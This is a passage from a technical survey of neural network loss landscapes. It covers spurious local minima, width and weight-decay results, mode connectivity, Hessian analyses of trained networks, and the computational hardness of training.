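If w and b are independent standard normal numbers, each unit starts out inactive with probability ¼. With two units, at least one starts out inactive in about 44% of runs, and none of those runs can reach the global minimum. With ten units, the chance that fewer than two can learn is only about 1 in 34,000. This is one reason extra units help even if the best fit does not need them.

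### What width guarantees

Many positive results for wide networks come from analyzing the output layer. Suppose a network with one hidden layer is trained on n examples, and let A be the matrix of hidden activations, with one row for each unit and one column for each example. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to the output weights is the error multiplied by Aᵀ. If A has rank n, this gradient is zero only when the error is zero, so every critical point where A has rank n is a global minimum. A can have rank n only if the network has at least n hidden units.

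A has a much lower rank at Yun and colleagues' spurious minima. Every unit is active on every example, so each row of A is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. With d inputs, the rank is at most d + 1, however many units there are. Yun and colleagues point out that such minima therefore exist even in networks with more hidden units than examples.

A hidden width of at least n does guarantee that the network has no spurious valleys, as Luca Venturi, Afonso Bandeira and Joan Bruna proved. From any setting of the weights, there is a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. The path can begin with a long flat stretch. In Yun and colleagues' construction, all hidden units but one have an output weight of zero, so their incoming weights can change without affecting the loss. Once such a unit is active on some examples and not on others, changing its output weight can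 lower the loss. But gradient descent does not follow the flat stretch, because the gradient there is zero.

Another approach is to ask how much of the weight space has spurious minima. The weight space of a ReLU network divides into activation regions, within which each hidden unit is active on a fixed set of examples. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that only a small fraction of these regions contain spurious minima once the width is roughly n/d, where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs, that is on the order of ten units. The paper also cites a proof that even infinitely wide ReLU networks can converge to spurious minima if their initial weights are small enough.

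### Residual networks

Kawaguchi later returned to nonlinear networks without assuming random gates. In 2018 Kawaguchi and Yoshua Bengio proved a guarantee for a type of residual network, in which a shortcut carries the input past the hidden layers and adds it to their output. With a single output, such a network computes

w(x + Vz(x)),

where w is a row of weights, V is a weight matrix and z can be any deep nonlinear network. They proved that no local minimum has a higher loss than linear regression on the same inputs.

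Suppose w is not zero, and let e be the error on an example. At a critical point, the derivative with respect to V is zero, so the sum of e·z(x) over the training examples is zero. The derivative with respect to w is also zero, so the sum of e·(x + Vz(x)) is zero. Subtracting V times the first sum from the second shows that the sum of e·x is zero too. The errors are therefore uncorrelated with both the inputs and the network's output, so replacing the network with any linear function of x cannot reduce the squared loss. The case w = 0 needs a separate argument.

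The guarantee gives an upper bound on the loss but does not prove that local minima are global. The spurious minima in Yun and colleagues' theorem have exactly the loss of linear regression, so a guarantee of this kind does not rule out similar minima in residual networks.

### Weight decay and width

Weight decay greatly increases the width needed for a favorable loss surface. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, Boursier and colleagues proved that almost all activation regions contain a global minimum and no spurious local minimum if the width is at least proportional to the smaller of n^d and 2ⁿ, times a logarithmic factor.

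Without weight decay, every set of weights that fits the data exactly is a global minimum, and there are many such sets. With weight decay, only the fits with the smallest weights come close to the minimum. Some optimal network uses at most n + 1 hidden units, each active on a particular set of examples. If a wider network has enough units with each of these activation patterns, its region contains a global minimum. The required width is therefore roughly the number of random patterns one must draw to get all the needed ones. For 100 examples with 10 inputs each, there are about 8 trillion possible patterns (counting the sign of each unit's output weight), whereas n/d is 10.

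Boursier and colleagues also proved that such a large width can be necessary. Suppose that the training inputs are mutually perpendicular and that, of 100 targets, 50 are positive and 50 are negative. If the weight decay is not too strong and the initial incoming weights have no preferred direction, gradient flow on a network of width m reaches a global minimum with probability at most m/2⁵⁰. For a million hidden units, that is about one in a billion. When gradient flow misses the global minimum, the network can still fit the data, but with larger weights than necessary. Boursier and colleagues suspect that the difference is often small.

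The theorem about activation regions covers their number, but not their size or where training leads. For one family of datasets, Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow from very small initial weights misses the global minimum at any width of two or more, with probability approaching one as the width increases. The trained network computes the same function as a single neuron, although weights pointing in two directions would give a lower regularized loss.

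Most of these end points are saddles rather than local minima. Gradient flow can converge to them from typical starting points because the theorems on avoiding strict saddles require a smooth loss, and a ReLU network's loss is not smooth. Once a neuron is inactive on every example, it receives no gradient from the data, so weight decay alone acts on it and shrinks its weights to zero, even though reusing the neuron would lower the loss.

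## Experiments on the minima and saddles of real networks

Bad minima exist in practical nonlinear networks, and experimenters can build them on purpose, but training with ordinary settings does not seem to end near them. It is less clear whether training ends at a minimum, because it is hard to confirm numerically that a point is critical. Even if a thousand runs all end at a low loss, there may still be bad minima that no run reached, and the end points may not be minima.

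### Final losses in wider networks

The spin-glass model predicts that large networks end at similar losses. Choromanska and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, which they shrank to 10 by 10 pixels. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units. Each started from random weights and was trained for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent.

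The final losses were closer together in wider networks. Wider networks also had lower losses, which could narrow the spread by itself, but the spread still shrank with width after Choromanska and colleagues divided the losses by a formula fitted to the average loss at each width. They also found that simulated annealing did no better than gradient descent on a subset of the images. Simulated annealing searches randomly without using gradients, so it cannot stall where the gradient is small.

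However, these were test losses, measured on images the networks had not trained on, while the theory is about the training loss. The correlation between test and training loss fell from 0.76 at width 25 to 0.41 at width 500, so similar test losses are only weak evidence that wide networks reach similar training losses.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

If two runs end at similar losses, they may have found two separate valleys or two places in the same one. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starts and looked for a path between their final weights, a and b. They used the curve

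(1 − t)²a + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²b,

which runs from a to b as t goes from 0 to 1 and bends toward a third set of weights, θ. To find a good θ, they repeatedly picked a random t and took a gradient step on θ that lowered the loss at that point of the curve.

The table gives training losses, including weight decay, for some of their networks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, and the ResNets are residual networks.

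| Network and data | Loss at the ends | Highest loss on the straight line | Highest loss on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 |

ResNet-164 misclassified 98.65% of its training images at the worst point on the straight line, about as many as random guessing would. It never misclassified more than 1% on the curve. Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths with a method adapted from quantum chemistry (*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, 2018).

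Two minima can be joined by a path of constant loss even if the loss rises on the straight line between them. In the network with two scalar weights, (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both global minima of ½(1 − vw)². The loss is about 0.16 at their midpoint, but it is zero all along the hyperbola vw = 1, which joins them.

Unlike moving along that hyperbola, which only rescales the weights, moving along the paths in large networks changes the network's output. For ResNet-164, Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one end point with those of a network 40% of the way along the curve. This was as accurate as averaging the predictions of the two end points, so the network partway along must have made substantially different predictions from the first end point.

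These results are evidence against the view that there are many isolated minima with similar losses. They provide little evidence about whether bad minima exist, because the method only connects solutions that training has already found.

### Bad minima built on purpose

*Local minima in training of neural networks* gives several datasets for which the loss has a local minimum far above the global one. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that the loss also has such minima on standard datasets. They proved that a ReLU network of any depth inherits the local minima of a linear classifier whose rank is limited by the width of the network's narrowest layer.

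The construction extends one by Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie to deeper networks and to any continuous loss. Both constructions keep every hidden unit active on every training example. The first layer computes the coordinates that the linear classifier uses and adds a large bias to keep the hidden units active. The middle layers pass these values on, and the last layer subtracts the effect of the bias.

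Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether training gets stuck at such points. They trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, copied it into a multilayer ReLU network by this construction, and continued training. They also tried ordinary random weights with unusual biases. The loss was cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

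| Start | Loss at start | Loss after training | Gradient norm after training | Estimated smallest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.60 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| Copy of the linear classifier | 1.5702 | 1.5699 | 0.041 | 0.0156 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |
| Random biases from −50 to 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 | 0.005 | 0.0000 |
| Random biases from −10 to 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 | 0.056 | 0.0013 |

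Training reached a loss close to zero from the default start but made almost no progress from the copied classifier. The runs with very large biases ended near 2.30, or log 10, which is the loss of a network that gives every class the same probability. With smaller biases, Goldblum and colleagues got a poor result only after they turned off momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. They concluded that bad minima are more common than people had believed, and that training avoids them because researchers have tuned initializations and optimizers over the years.

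Some of these end points may not be minima. Goldblum and colleagues estimated the smallest eigenvalue with 500 iterations of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until the direction with the largest eigenvalue dominates. Finding the smallest eigenvalue this way requires first shifting the Hessian by at least half its largest eigenvalue. For the copied classifier, the largest eigenvalue was about 113,599, compared with 24 after ordinary training. With a shift that large, the vector's component along a direction of curvature −1 grows less than 1% more than its component along a flat direction over 500 iterations. The positive estimate of 0.0156 therefore cannot rule out downward curvature. The theorem is better evidence of a local minimum nearby.

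When Goldblum and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the default initialization led to a loss of 0.00014. Three initializations with unusual biases and one with all weights at zero ended near 2.30 (log 10). They did not report Hessian eigenvalues for these runs. A deep linear network initialized at zero also stays there, and that point is a saddle, so a run stuck near log 10 has not necessarily found a minimum.

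### Where training stops

Dauphin and colleagues showed that training can appear to have converged when the error can still be reduced. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with seven hidden layers on full-size MNIST images. Stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Continuing from there with their saddle-free Newton method, which divides each step by the absolute value of the curvature, lowered the error to 0.57, below the previous best published result of 0.69.

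The same switch helped a recurrent network with 120 hidden units that predicted the next character in a text. Its Hessian also had fewer negative eigenvalues afterward. Neither run had stalled at a good minimum. But the stall alone doesn't prove a saddle was nearby, because gradient descent is also slow in a long, gently sloping valley.

Three years later, Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, argued that even successful training ends at saddles. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 25 units and computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end. For CIFAR-10, the inputs were 256 features from a larger trained network rather than the images. The results are averages over eight runs:

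| Data and optimizer | Weights | Negative eigenvalues | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, momentum | 19,885 | 2,383 | 96.35% |
| MNIST, Adagrad | 19,885 | 3,123 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 features, momentum | 6,685 | 410 | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10 features, Adam | 6,685 | 1,515 | 96.04% |

With momentum, about 12% of the eigenvalues on MNIST were negative. Ge, Huang and colleagues had proposed adding random noise to the gradient to escape saddles, but with noise 2,713 eigenvalues were still negative. On MNIST about 1,620 more were zero, so Sankar and Balasubramanian concluded that deep networks converge to degenerate saddles, where the Hessian has some zero eigenvalues.

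A negative eigenvalue indicates a saddle only if the gradient is zero. Sankar and Balasubramanian stopped training when the error barely changed between epochs, and did not report the size of the gradient. In the network with two scalar weights, the loss at v = w = 1.005 is only 0.00005 and the nearest critical points are global minima, but the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −0.01. This eigenvalue is zero at the minimum, and a tiny step to one side makes it negative. Large networks have many flat directions, so stopping slightly short of a minimum could produce many negative eigenvalues. The published counts do not rule this out, because they give the signs of the eigenvalues but not their sizes.

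Much of the degeneracy also has a simpler explanation. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are always black, and a weight attached to such a pixel never affects the loss, so it adds a zero eigenvalue wherever training stops. Several experiments found 1,625 zero eigenvalues, which is the number expected if 65 pixels are always black and each connects to 25 hidden units (65 × 25 = 1,625).

Choromanska and colleagues also examined the Hessian at the end of training. They set all eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero and found that at most about 1% were negative. For their networks of width 25, 1% is roughly 28 directions.

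With cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, a successful training run often cannot end at a minimum. If the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1.01 makes it more confident in every correct answer and lowers the loss. The gradient is therefore not zero, so the network is at neither a minimum nor a saddle. Training stops because the remaining improvement is small.

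### Searching for critical points

Researchers can search for critical points directly instead of examining where training stops. Newton's method works for this because, unlike gradient descent, it moves toward saddles as well as minima. Dauphin and colleagues ran 200 such searches for a small network on shrunken MNIST images. Half started near weights that a network had passed through during training, and half at random weights. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 small tanh networks for between 10 and 300 epochs and started a search from each.

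The critical points that Dauphin and colleagues found fitted the random-function picture. Points with higher error had a larger fraction of negative eigenvalues, and they found no minima with high error. Many eigenvalues were close to zero, which they took as a sign of plateaus around the critical points.

Those near-zero eigenvalues are also a reason to doubt the searches. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that such methods often stop where the gradient is not zero. If the gradient is g and the Hessian is H, Newton's method looks for a step p that satisfies

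Hp = −g.

This equation has no solution if g is nonzero and Hg = 0. Moving along the gradient then leaves the gradient unchanged to first order, and the method has no useful step. Frye and colleagues call such a point gradient-flat.

One of their examples, reduced to a single variable, is

x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x.

Its derivative, x³ − 6x + 9, is zero only at x = −3, but also has a local minimum at x = √2, where it equals about 3.34. A search for critical points that minimizes the size of the gradient can therefore get stuck at a bad local minimum, x = √2, far from the function's one critical point.

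Frye and colleagues first tested a modern version of Newton's method on a linear autoencoder with 16 inputs and 4 hidden units, because Baldi and Hornik's theorem gives all its critical points. In successful runs, the squared gradient norm typically fell below 10⁻³⁰, and the points found had the correct losses and fractions of negative eigenvalues. But when they stopped the searches as soon as the squared norm fell below 10⁻², the relation between loss and the fraction of negative eigenvalues was badly wrong.

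They then tried a nonlinear autoencoder with hidden layers of 8 and 16 units, trained on MNIST images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Its activation function was Swish, a smooth relative of the rectifier. Each of the 100 searches began at weights from an ordinary training run and lasted 500 iterations. They counted a point as critical if its squared gradient norm was below 10⁻¹⁰:

| Where the search ended | Share of runs |
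|---|---|
| Near a critical point | 14% |
| In a gradient-flat region | 28% |
| Neither | 58% |

At some stage, 89 of the searches passed through a region that was almost entirely gradient-flat in this sense. A small gradient does not reliably show that a search has found a critical point. One search ended at a gradient-flat point with a squared gradient norm of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is smaller than any value during ordinary training but 200,000 times the cutoff.

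When Frye and colleagues plotted loss against the fraction of negative eigenvalues at the flattest points of their searches, the plot looked much like the one by Dauphin and colleagues, although most of the points were not critical. The few that were critical looked different, with the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero and only a small fraction of negative eigenvalues. The pattern Dauphin and colleagues reported is therefore not good evidence about critical points.

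Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient was at the points they counted. In 2017 Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri made similar measurements and required a squared gradient norm below 10⁻⁶, but Frye and colleagues found many noncritical points with squared norms around that size. The earlier counts may still describe the curvature in regions that training passes through, but they do not establish that high-loss critical points are nearly always saddles or that bad minima are rare.

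Frye and colleagues did find one bad minimum, in a network with more weights than it needed. The training data were 50 images of the digits 0 and 1 with shuffled labels, and after ordinary training the network classified at least 48 correctly. But a search for critical points ended at a point where the Hessian had no negative eigenvalues and the loss was log 2, the loss of a network that gives both labels equal probability.

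The point was probably the origin. The network had three weight matrices, no biases, weight decay, and an activation function that is zero at zero, so the origin must be a local minimum, as it is in linear networks with three matrices and weight decay. The loss at the origin is exactly log 2. The network has bad minima, but the training runs did not end at one.

Even an exact critical point can be hard to classify. Safran and Shamir could certify their local minima because every Hessian eigenvalue was positive by a margin larger than the possible numerical error. Networks with flat directions have zero eigenvalues at their minima, so this test cannot work for them. A non-strict saddle can also have zero eigenvalues and no negative ones, and rounding errors can make a zero eigenvalue slightly positive or negative.

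The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. It has about 395 million entries for the MNIST network that Sankar and Balasubramanian studied, and a trillion for a network with a million weights. The complete eigenvalue counts in these experiments therefore come from very small networks, and none of them is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Frye and colleagues expect gradient-flat regions to be even more common in larger networks, whose Hessians tend to have more eigenvalues near zero.

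## Worst-case hardness and practical ease of training

Training neural networks is NP-hard in general, yet practitioners routinely train large ones. Kawaguchi's theorem does not explain this contrast, because standard linear algebra already gave the global minimum of a deep linear network. Moreover, a loss without bad local minima can still be hard to minimize.

### What the early theorems prove

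If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time unless P = NP, though many instances may still be easy. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time.

Kawaguchi cites two hardness results in the introduction. One is from Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, which studies a network with n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs +1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and −1 otherwise. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds classify a given training set correctly.

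Their proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training problem. The task there is to divide some items into two groups so that no set on a given list falls entirely within one group. Suppose there are three items and the list is {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The training set then has

- negative examples at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), one for each item;
- positive examples at (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the last two for the listed sets.

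Each hidden unit separates some negative examples from the origin, and the items those examples represent form one group. If a unit separated both item 1 and item 2 from the origin, it would also separate their sum, the positive example (1, 1, 0). A correct classifier therefore gives a valid split, here {1, 3} and {2}. Blum and Rivest added six more examples to stop the output unit from combining the hidden units in any other way.

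Kawaguchi accurately summarized Blum and Rivest's result as a proof that training a very simple network is NP-hard. But gradient descent cannot train that network, because it uses threshold units, whose output is constant except where it jumps, so the gradient is zero wherever it is defined. Blum and Rivest left the case of smooth activation functions as an open problem.

The second result comes from Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*. Kawaguchi cited them for the claim that finding a global minimum of a general non-convex function is NP-complete. The correct term is NP-hard, which Kawaguchi and Kaelbling (2020), in *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*, used when citing the same paper. Murty and Kabadi needed only a short example to prove it. Given positive integers d_1, …, d_n and a target d_0, they minimize

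(Σ d_j y_j − d_0)² + Σ y_j(1 − y_j)

with every y_j between 0 and 1. The minimum is zero exactly when some of the integers add up to d_0, and deciding whether they do is NP-complete.

Their main theorem is about local minima. Even for quadratic functions with simple linear constraints, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given point is *not* a local minimum. They extended the hardness to functions without constraints, of the form

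h(u) = Σ d_ij u_i² u_j².

The gradient and Hessian of h are both zero at u = 0, so the fourth-order terms determine whether the origin is a local minimum. The loss of a linear network with four matrices is flat in the same way at the all-zero point, but Kawaguchi's theorem shows that this point is a saddle.

The hardness of testing whether a point is a local minimum does not by itself imply that finding one is hard. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) proved that finding a local minimum of a quadratic function with linear constraints is also hard, unless P = NP.

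### ReLU networks

Later theorems apply to networks that people do train by gradient descent. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) considers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. Earlier proofs that training even a single ReLU is NP-hard required the number of inputs to grow. Froese and Hertrich proved that, even with only two inputs, it is NP-hard to decide whether k hidden units can fit n examples with zero error.

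The hardness proof uses a function called a levee, which is zero outside a stripe in the plane. Across the stripe, it rises to 1, stays flat and falls back to zero. Building a levee takes four ReLUs. The training examples are placed so that only a few orientations of the levee fit them, which turns a continuous choice of weights into a choice among a few options. Many such choices together encode an NP-complete logic problem.

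Approximation in the usual sense does not help with the question of zero error, because an algorithm that guaranteed an error at most 1,000 times the minimum would have to reach zero whenever zero is possible. The best exact algorithm they cite takes time roughly proportional to 2^k n^{dk} for k hidden units, n examples and d inputs. With ten hidden units, 100 examples and two inputs, that is about 10⁴³ steps. Their theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no exact algorithm can run in polynomial time as both the network and the dataset grow.

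Training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs is in NP when the network has one output, but the problem appears to become even harder with a second. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) proved that with two inputs and two outputs, the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). This class contains the problems no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger.

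One reason for the difference is that the weights of an exact fit may have no short description. Bertschinger and colleagues showed that some datasets with rational entries can be fitted exactly with weights involving √2 but not with rational weights alone. Computers, however, round their numbers. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) showed in *Why ReLU?* that training deep ReLU networks is NP-complete when the weights are limited to a polynomial number of bits. The extra difficulty of ∃ℝ therefore comes from exact real arithmetic, but training is still NP-hard with rounding.

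Rounding the weights does not help as much when the activation function is a nonlinear polynomial such as x². Squaring a number roughly doubles its number of digits, so after 50 layers an intermediate value can have hundreds of trillions of digits. Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that training such networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of NP problems, though they needed an unusual loss function.

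Choosing the size of a network is hard too. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden neurons for these networks is NP-hard, even when they have one input and one output.

### The linear problem was never hard

A fully connected linear network escapes all these results because its layers collapse into one matrix. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, point out that training it under squared loss is reduced-rank regression, which has an explicit solution at any depth. When XXᵀ is invertible, one can compute the solution as follows:

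1. Solve the least-squares problem to get the regression solution W*.
2. Find the singular value decomposition of W*X and keep the left singular vectors with the p largest singular values. These are the top eigenvectors of Σ.
3. Project W* onto their span.
4. Write the result as a product of two matrices whose inner dimension is at most p, put these in the first and last layers, and let the middle layers pass p values through unchanged.

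For Y = diag(3, 1) and hidden width one, keeping only the largest singular value gives diag(3, 0) without any gradient descent. The 2016 theorem doesn't conflict with NP-hardness, because it concerns a problem that was already easy to solve. Its contribution is to show that local search, which doesn't compute singular values, has no spurious minima to get stuck in.

The ease of training depends on the network being fully connected as well as linear. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that training is ∃ℝ-complete for linear networks with one hidden layer and three outputs if some connections may be missing. A missing connection fixes one entry of a weight matrix at zero, so the network can no longer produce every matrix of the permitted rank. Kawaguchi's theorem does not cover such networks, because its proof changes entries that would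 have to stay zero. Bertschinger and colleagues note that the same instances would be easy with all the connections in place. Brand and colleagues add that missing connections cause no such difficulty when there is only one output.

### Unequal weights on the errors

A small change to the loss is enough to make even a fully connected linear network hard to train. Take two weight matrices, hidden width one and X equal to the identity, so that the end-to-end matrix is uvᵀ for two vectors u and v. If each squared error has its own positive weight K_ij, the loss is

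Σ K_ij (Y_ij − u_i v_j)².

Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, proved that minimizing the weighted squared error of a low-rank approximation to a target matrix Y is NP-hard, even if every entry Y_ij is 0 or 1. If all the weights are equal, a singular value decomposition solves the problem.

Gillis and Glineur's proof gives weight 1 to errors where Y is one and a very large weight to errors where Y is zero. To keep the loss small, the product uvᵀ must be close to zero wherever Y is zero, so at best it matches a block of ones, formed by choosing some rows and some columns. Each 1 outside the block adds about 1 to the loss, so minimizing the loss amounts to finding the largest block of ones, which is NP-hard. Blocks that cannot be enlarged can give local minima. A three-by-three example has four such blocks, and Gillis and Glineur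 found a local minimum near each.

Unequal weights leave the problem easy if they have the form K_ij = s_i t_j, with one factor for the output and one for the training example, because rescaling the rows and columns of Y then turns it back into ordinary low-rank approximation. Such weights can make some outputs or some examples count more than others. The two-by-two loss that counts off-diagonal errors K times has this form only when K = 1.

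Trager and colleagues showed that changing the loss of a network with a bottleneck can also create bad minima. Weighted low-rank approximation has bad minima and is NP-hard, which fits Kawaguchi's argument that non-convex problems are hard because an algorithm would have to search the whole space if poor minima were everywhere. Kawaguchi added that without poor minima, saddle points are the main remaining concern. However, a problem can still be NP-hard without bad minima.

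### Removing every bad minimum with extra neurons

In 2018 Shiyu Liang and co-authors proved that adding one neuron to a network can eliminate all its bad local minima, for binary classification with a particular smooth loss. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling extended this to any number of outputs and any differentiable convex loss. The original network can have any architecture. They add the term

a_k exp(w_kᵀx + b_k)

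to each output k, and a penalty λ‖a‖² to the loss. At every local minimum of the new loss, all the a_k are zero, so the extra neurons have no effect, and the original weights are a global minimum of the original loss.

The first part of the conclusion follows from two derivatives. Let S_k be the average, over the training examples, of exp(w_kᵀx + b_k) times the derivative of the loss with respect to output k. The derivative of the new loss with respect to b_k is a_k S_k, and the derivative with respect to a_k is S_k + 2λa_k. Both are zero at a local minimum. Multiplying the second by a_k and subtracting the first gives 2λa_k² = 0, so a_k = 0.

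Once a_k is zero, small changes to w_k and b_k leave the loss unchanged, so the resulting points are also local minima. S_k must therefore be zero for all nearby values of w_k. If the training inputs are all different, this requires the derivative of the loss to be zero on every example. Since the loss is convex in the output, the network then fits each example as well as any function could.

This also proves that if the original network cannot fit all the examples perfectly, the new squared loss has no local minima, so the theorem holds vacuously. If the network can fit them, doing so with a = 0 gives a global minimum with zero loss. For distinct inputs and squared loss, the new loss therefore has a local minimum exactly when the original network can fit the data with zero error. Froese and Hertrich proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can do this is NP-hard. Adding the neurons takes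 little computation, so it cannot make training easy in general unless P = NP.

Gradient descent on the new loss can instead keep improving forever while the extra weights run off to infinity. Suppose there is one training example, with input 0 and target 1, and the original network is at a bad local minimum where its output is 0. With λ = ½, the loss is

½(1 − a e^b)² + ½a².

The best a for each b gives these values:

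| b | Best a | New loss | Original network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.060 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.0090 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.00017 | 0.5 |

As b grows, the new loss approaches zero, but the extra neuron does all the fitting. If the original weights begin exactly at their bad minimum, their gradient is zero and they never move. Removing the neuron would then restore the original error. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling warned that eliminating bad minima does not guarantee efficient training, and they analyzed one way gradient-based methods can fail.

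A minimum at infinity can also occur without added neurons. Gillis and Glineur give a two-by-two target with ones on the diagonal, a zero in the lower left corner and a missing upper right entry. The rank-one matrix uvᵀ with u = (1, ε) and v = (1, 1/ε) fits the diagonal exactly and has an error of ε in the lower left corner. The loss approaches zero as ε shrinks, but one weight grows without limit, and no rank-one matrix has zero loss.

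Training can be slow even when a global minimum exists and there are no bad local minima. In deep linear networks with scalar weights, the number of steps gradient descent takes can grow exponentially with depth.

### Escaping saddles of higher order

Non-strict saddles are a further obstacle to inferring easy training from the absence of bad minima. In 2016, Animashree Anandkumar and Rong Ge designed a method that uses third derivatives to escape some of them. It is guaranteed to converge to a point where

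- the gradient is zero;
- the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue;
- the third derivative is zero along every direction in which the Hessian has zero curvature.

Third-order terms are manageable because they change sign when the direction reverses. If the curvature in one direction is zero and the loss rises at third order, the loss falls in the opposite direction. The method searches for directions in which the third-order term outweighs the curvature, and a random choice within a suitable subspace is enough.

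A fourth-order term has the same value in opposite directions, so a function can rise in most directions and fall in a few that are hard to find. Murty and Kabadi's function h is of this kind. Anandkumar and Ge proved that extending their guarantee to fourth order is NP-hard for general functions.

This makes linear networks with three matrices an easy case. At any of their non-strict saddles, changing all three matrices along the next eigenvector doesn't affect the loss at second order but lowers it at third order. So under Kawaguchi's assumptions, only global minima meet the three conditions, and the method should reach one as long as the weights stay in a bounded region where its smoothness assumptions hold.

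With N matrices, the loss near the all-zero point first changes at order N. For N = 4, the first three derivatives are all zero there, so the method could stop at that point.

The hardness theorem covers arbitrary fourth-order terms, but those of a linear network have a simple structure, so the theorem does not imply that leaving this saddle is NP-hard. Let σ be the largest singular value of YXᵀ. Aligning the first and last matrices with the corresponding singular vectors, connecting them through one unit in each hidden layer, and giving every matrix size ε lowers the loss by about σε^N. A method designed for linear networks can find this direction with a singular value decomposition. Gradient descent uses only the gradient, which is tiny near the saddle.

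### Why training is often easy in practice

Training may be easier in practice because typical data are easier than the datasets in hardness proofs, which encode logic puzzles. Froese and Hertrich note that assumptions about the data distribution can often overcome such hardness. There is limited evidence that this explains practice, and well-behaved inputs are not enough by themselves. Most of Safran and Shamir's runs with 20 neurons ended at spurious minima, even though the inputs were normally distributed.

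The evidence for extra width is better. The hardness theorem for two-dimensional inputs applies only when the network has fewer hidden units than examples. With n ReLUs, one can easily fit any n examples with different inputs. One projects the inputs onto a line so that they land at different points t_1 < t_2 < … < t_n, then makes the first unit switch on before t_1, the second at t_1, the third at t_2, and so on. Only the first unit affects the output at t_1, and only the first two affect it at t_2, so the output weights can be set one at a time.

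A larger model can also be easier to train. Blum and Rivest showed that training their network is NP-hard for inputs with three possible values if its output unit computes "exactly one of the two". However, a single threshold unit can classify the same data if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs (about 5,000 products for 100 inputs), and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. Fitting this larger model does not show whether the smaller network could also fit the data.

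These constructions show that a good fit is easy to find, and the wide-network theorems show that gradient descent finds one under suitable conditions. However, practical networks often have far fewer units per layer than training examples, so results that require one unit per example do not directly explain their success. Much less extra width may be enough in some cases, as it was in Safran and Shamir's smaller networks.

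The starting point affects which part of the loss surface training encounters. Wendin and Altafini note that linear networks converge faster when training starts farther from the origin, and in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, very large initial biases were enough to make training fail. But no rule for choosing the starting point can overcome worst-case hardness unless P = NP, because the rule and the training method together are just another algorithm.

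Practitioners also stop before reaching an exact minimum, and some hardness theorems have little relevance to the accuracy they need. For a ten-by-ten matrix, Gillis and Glineur's bound applies to errors in the loss below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Abrahamsen and colleagues did not know whether it is still hard to come within a small ε of the minimum, and they warned against treating ∃ℝ-completeness as settling how hard a problem is in practice.

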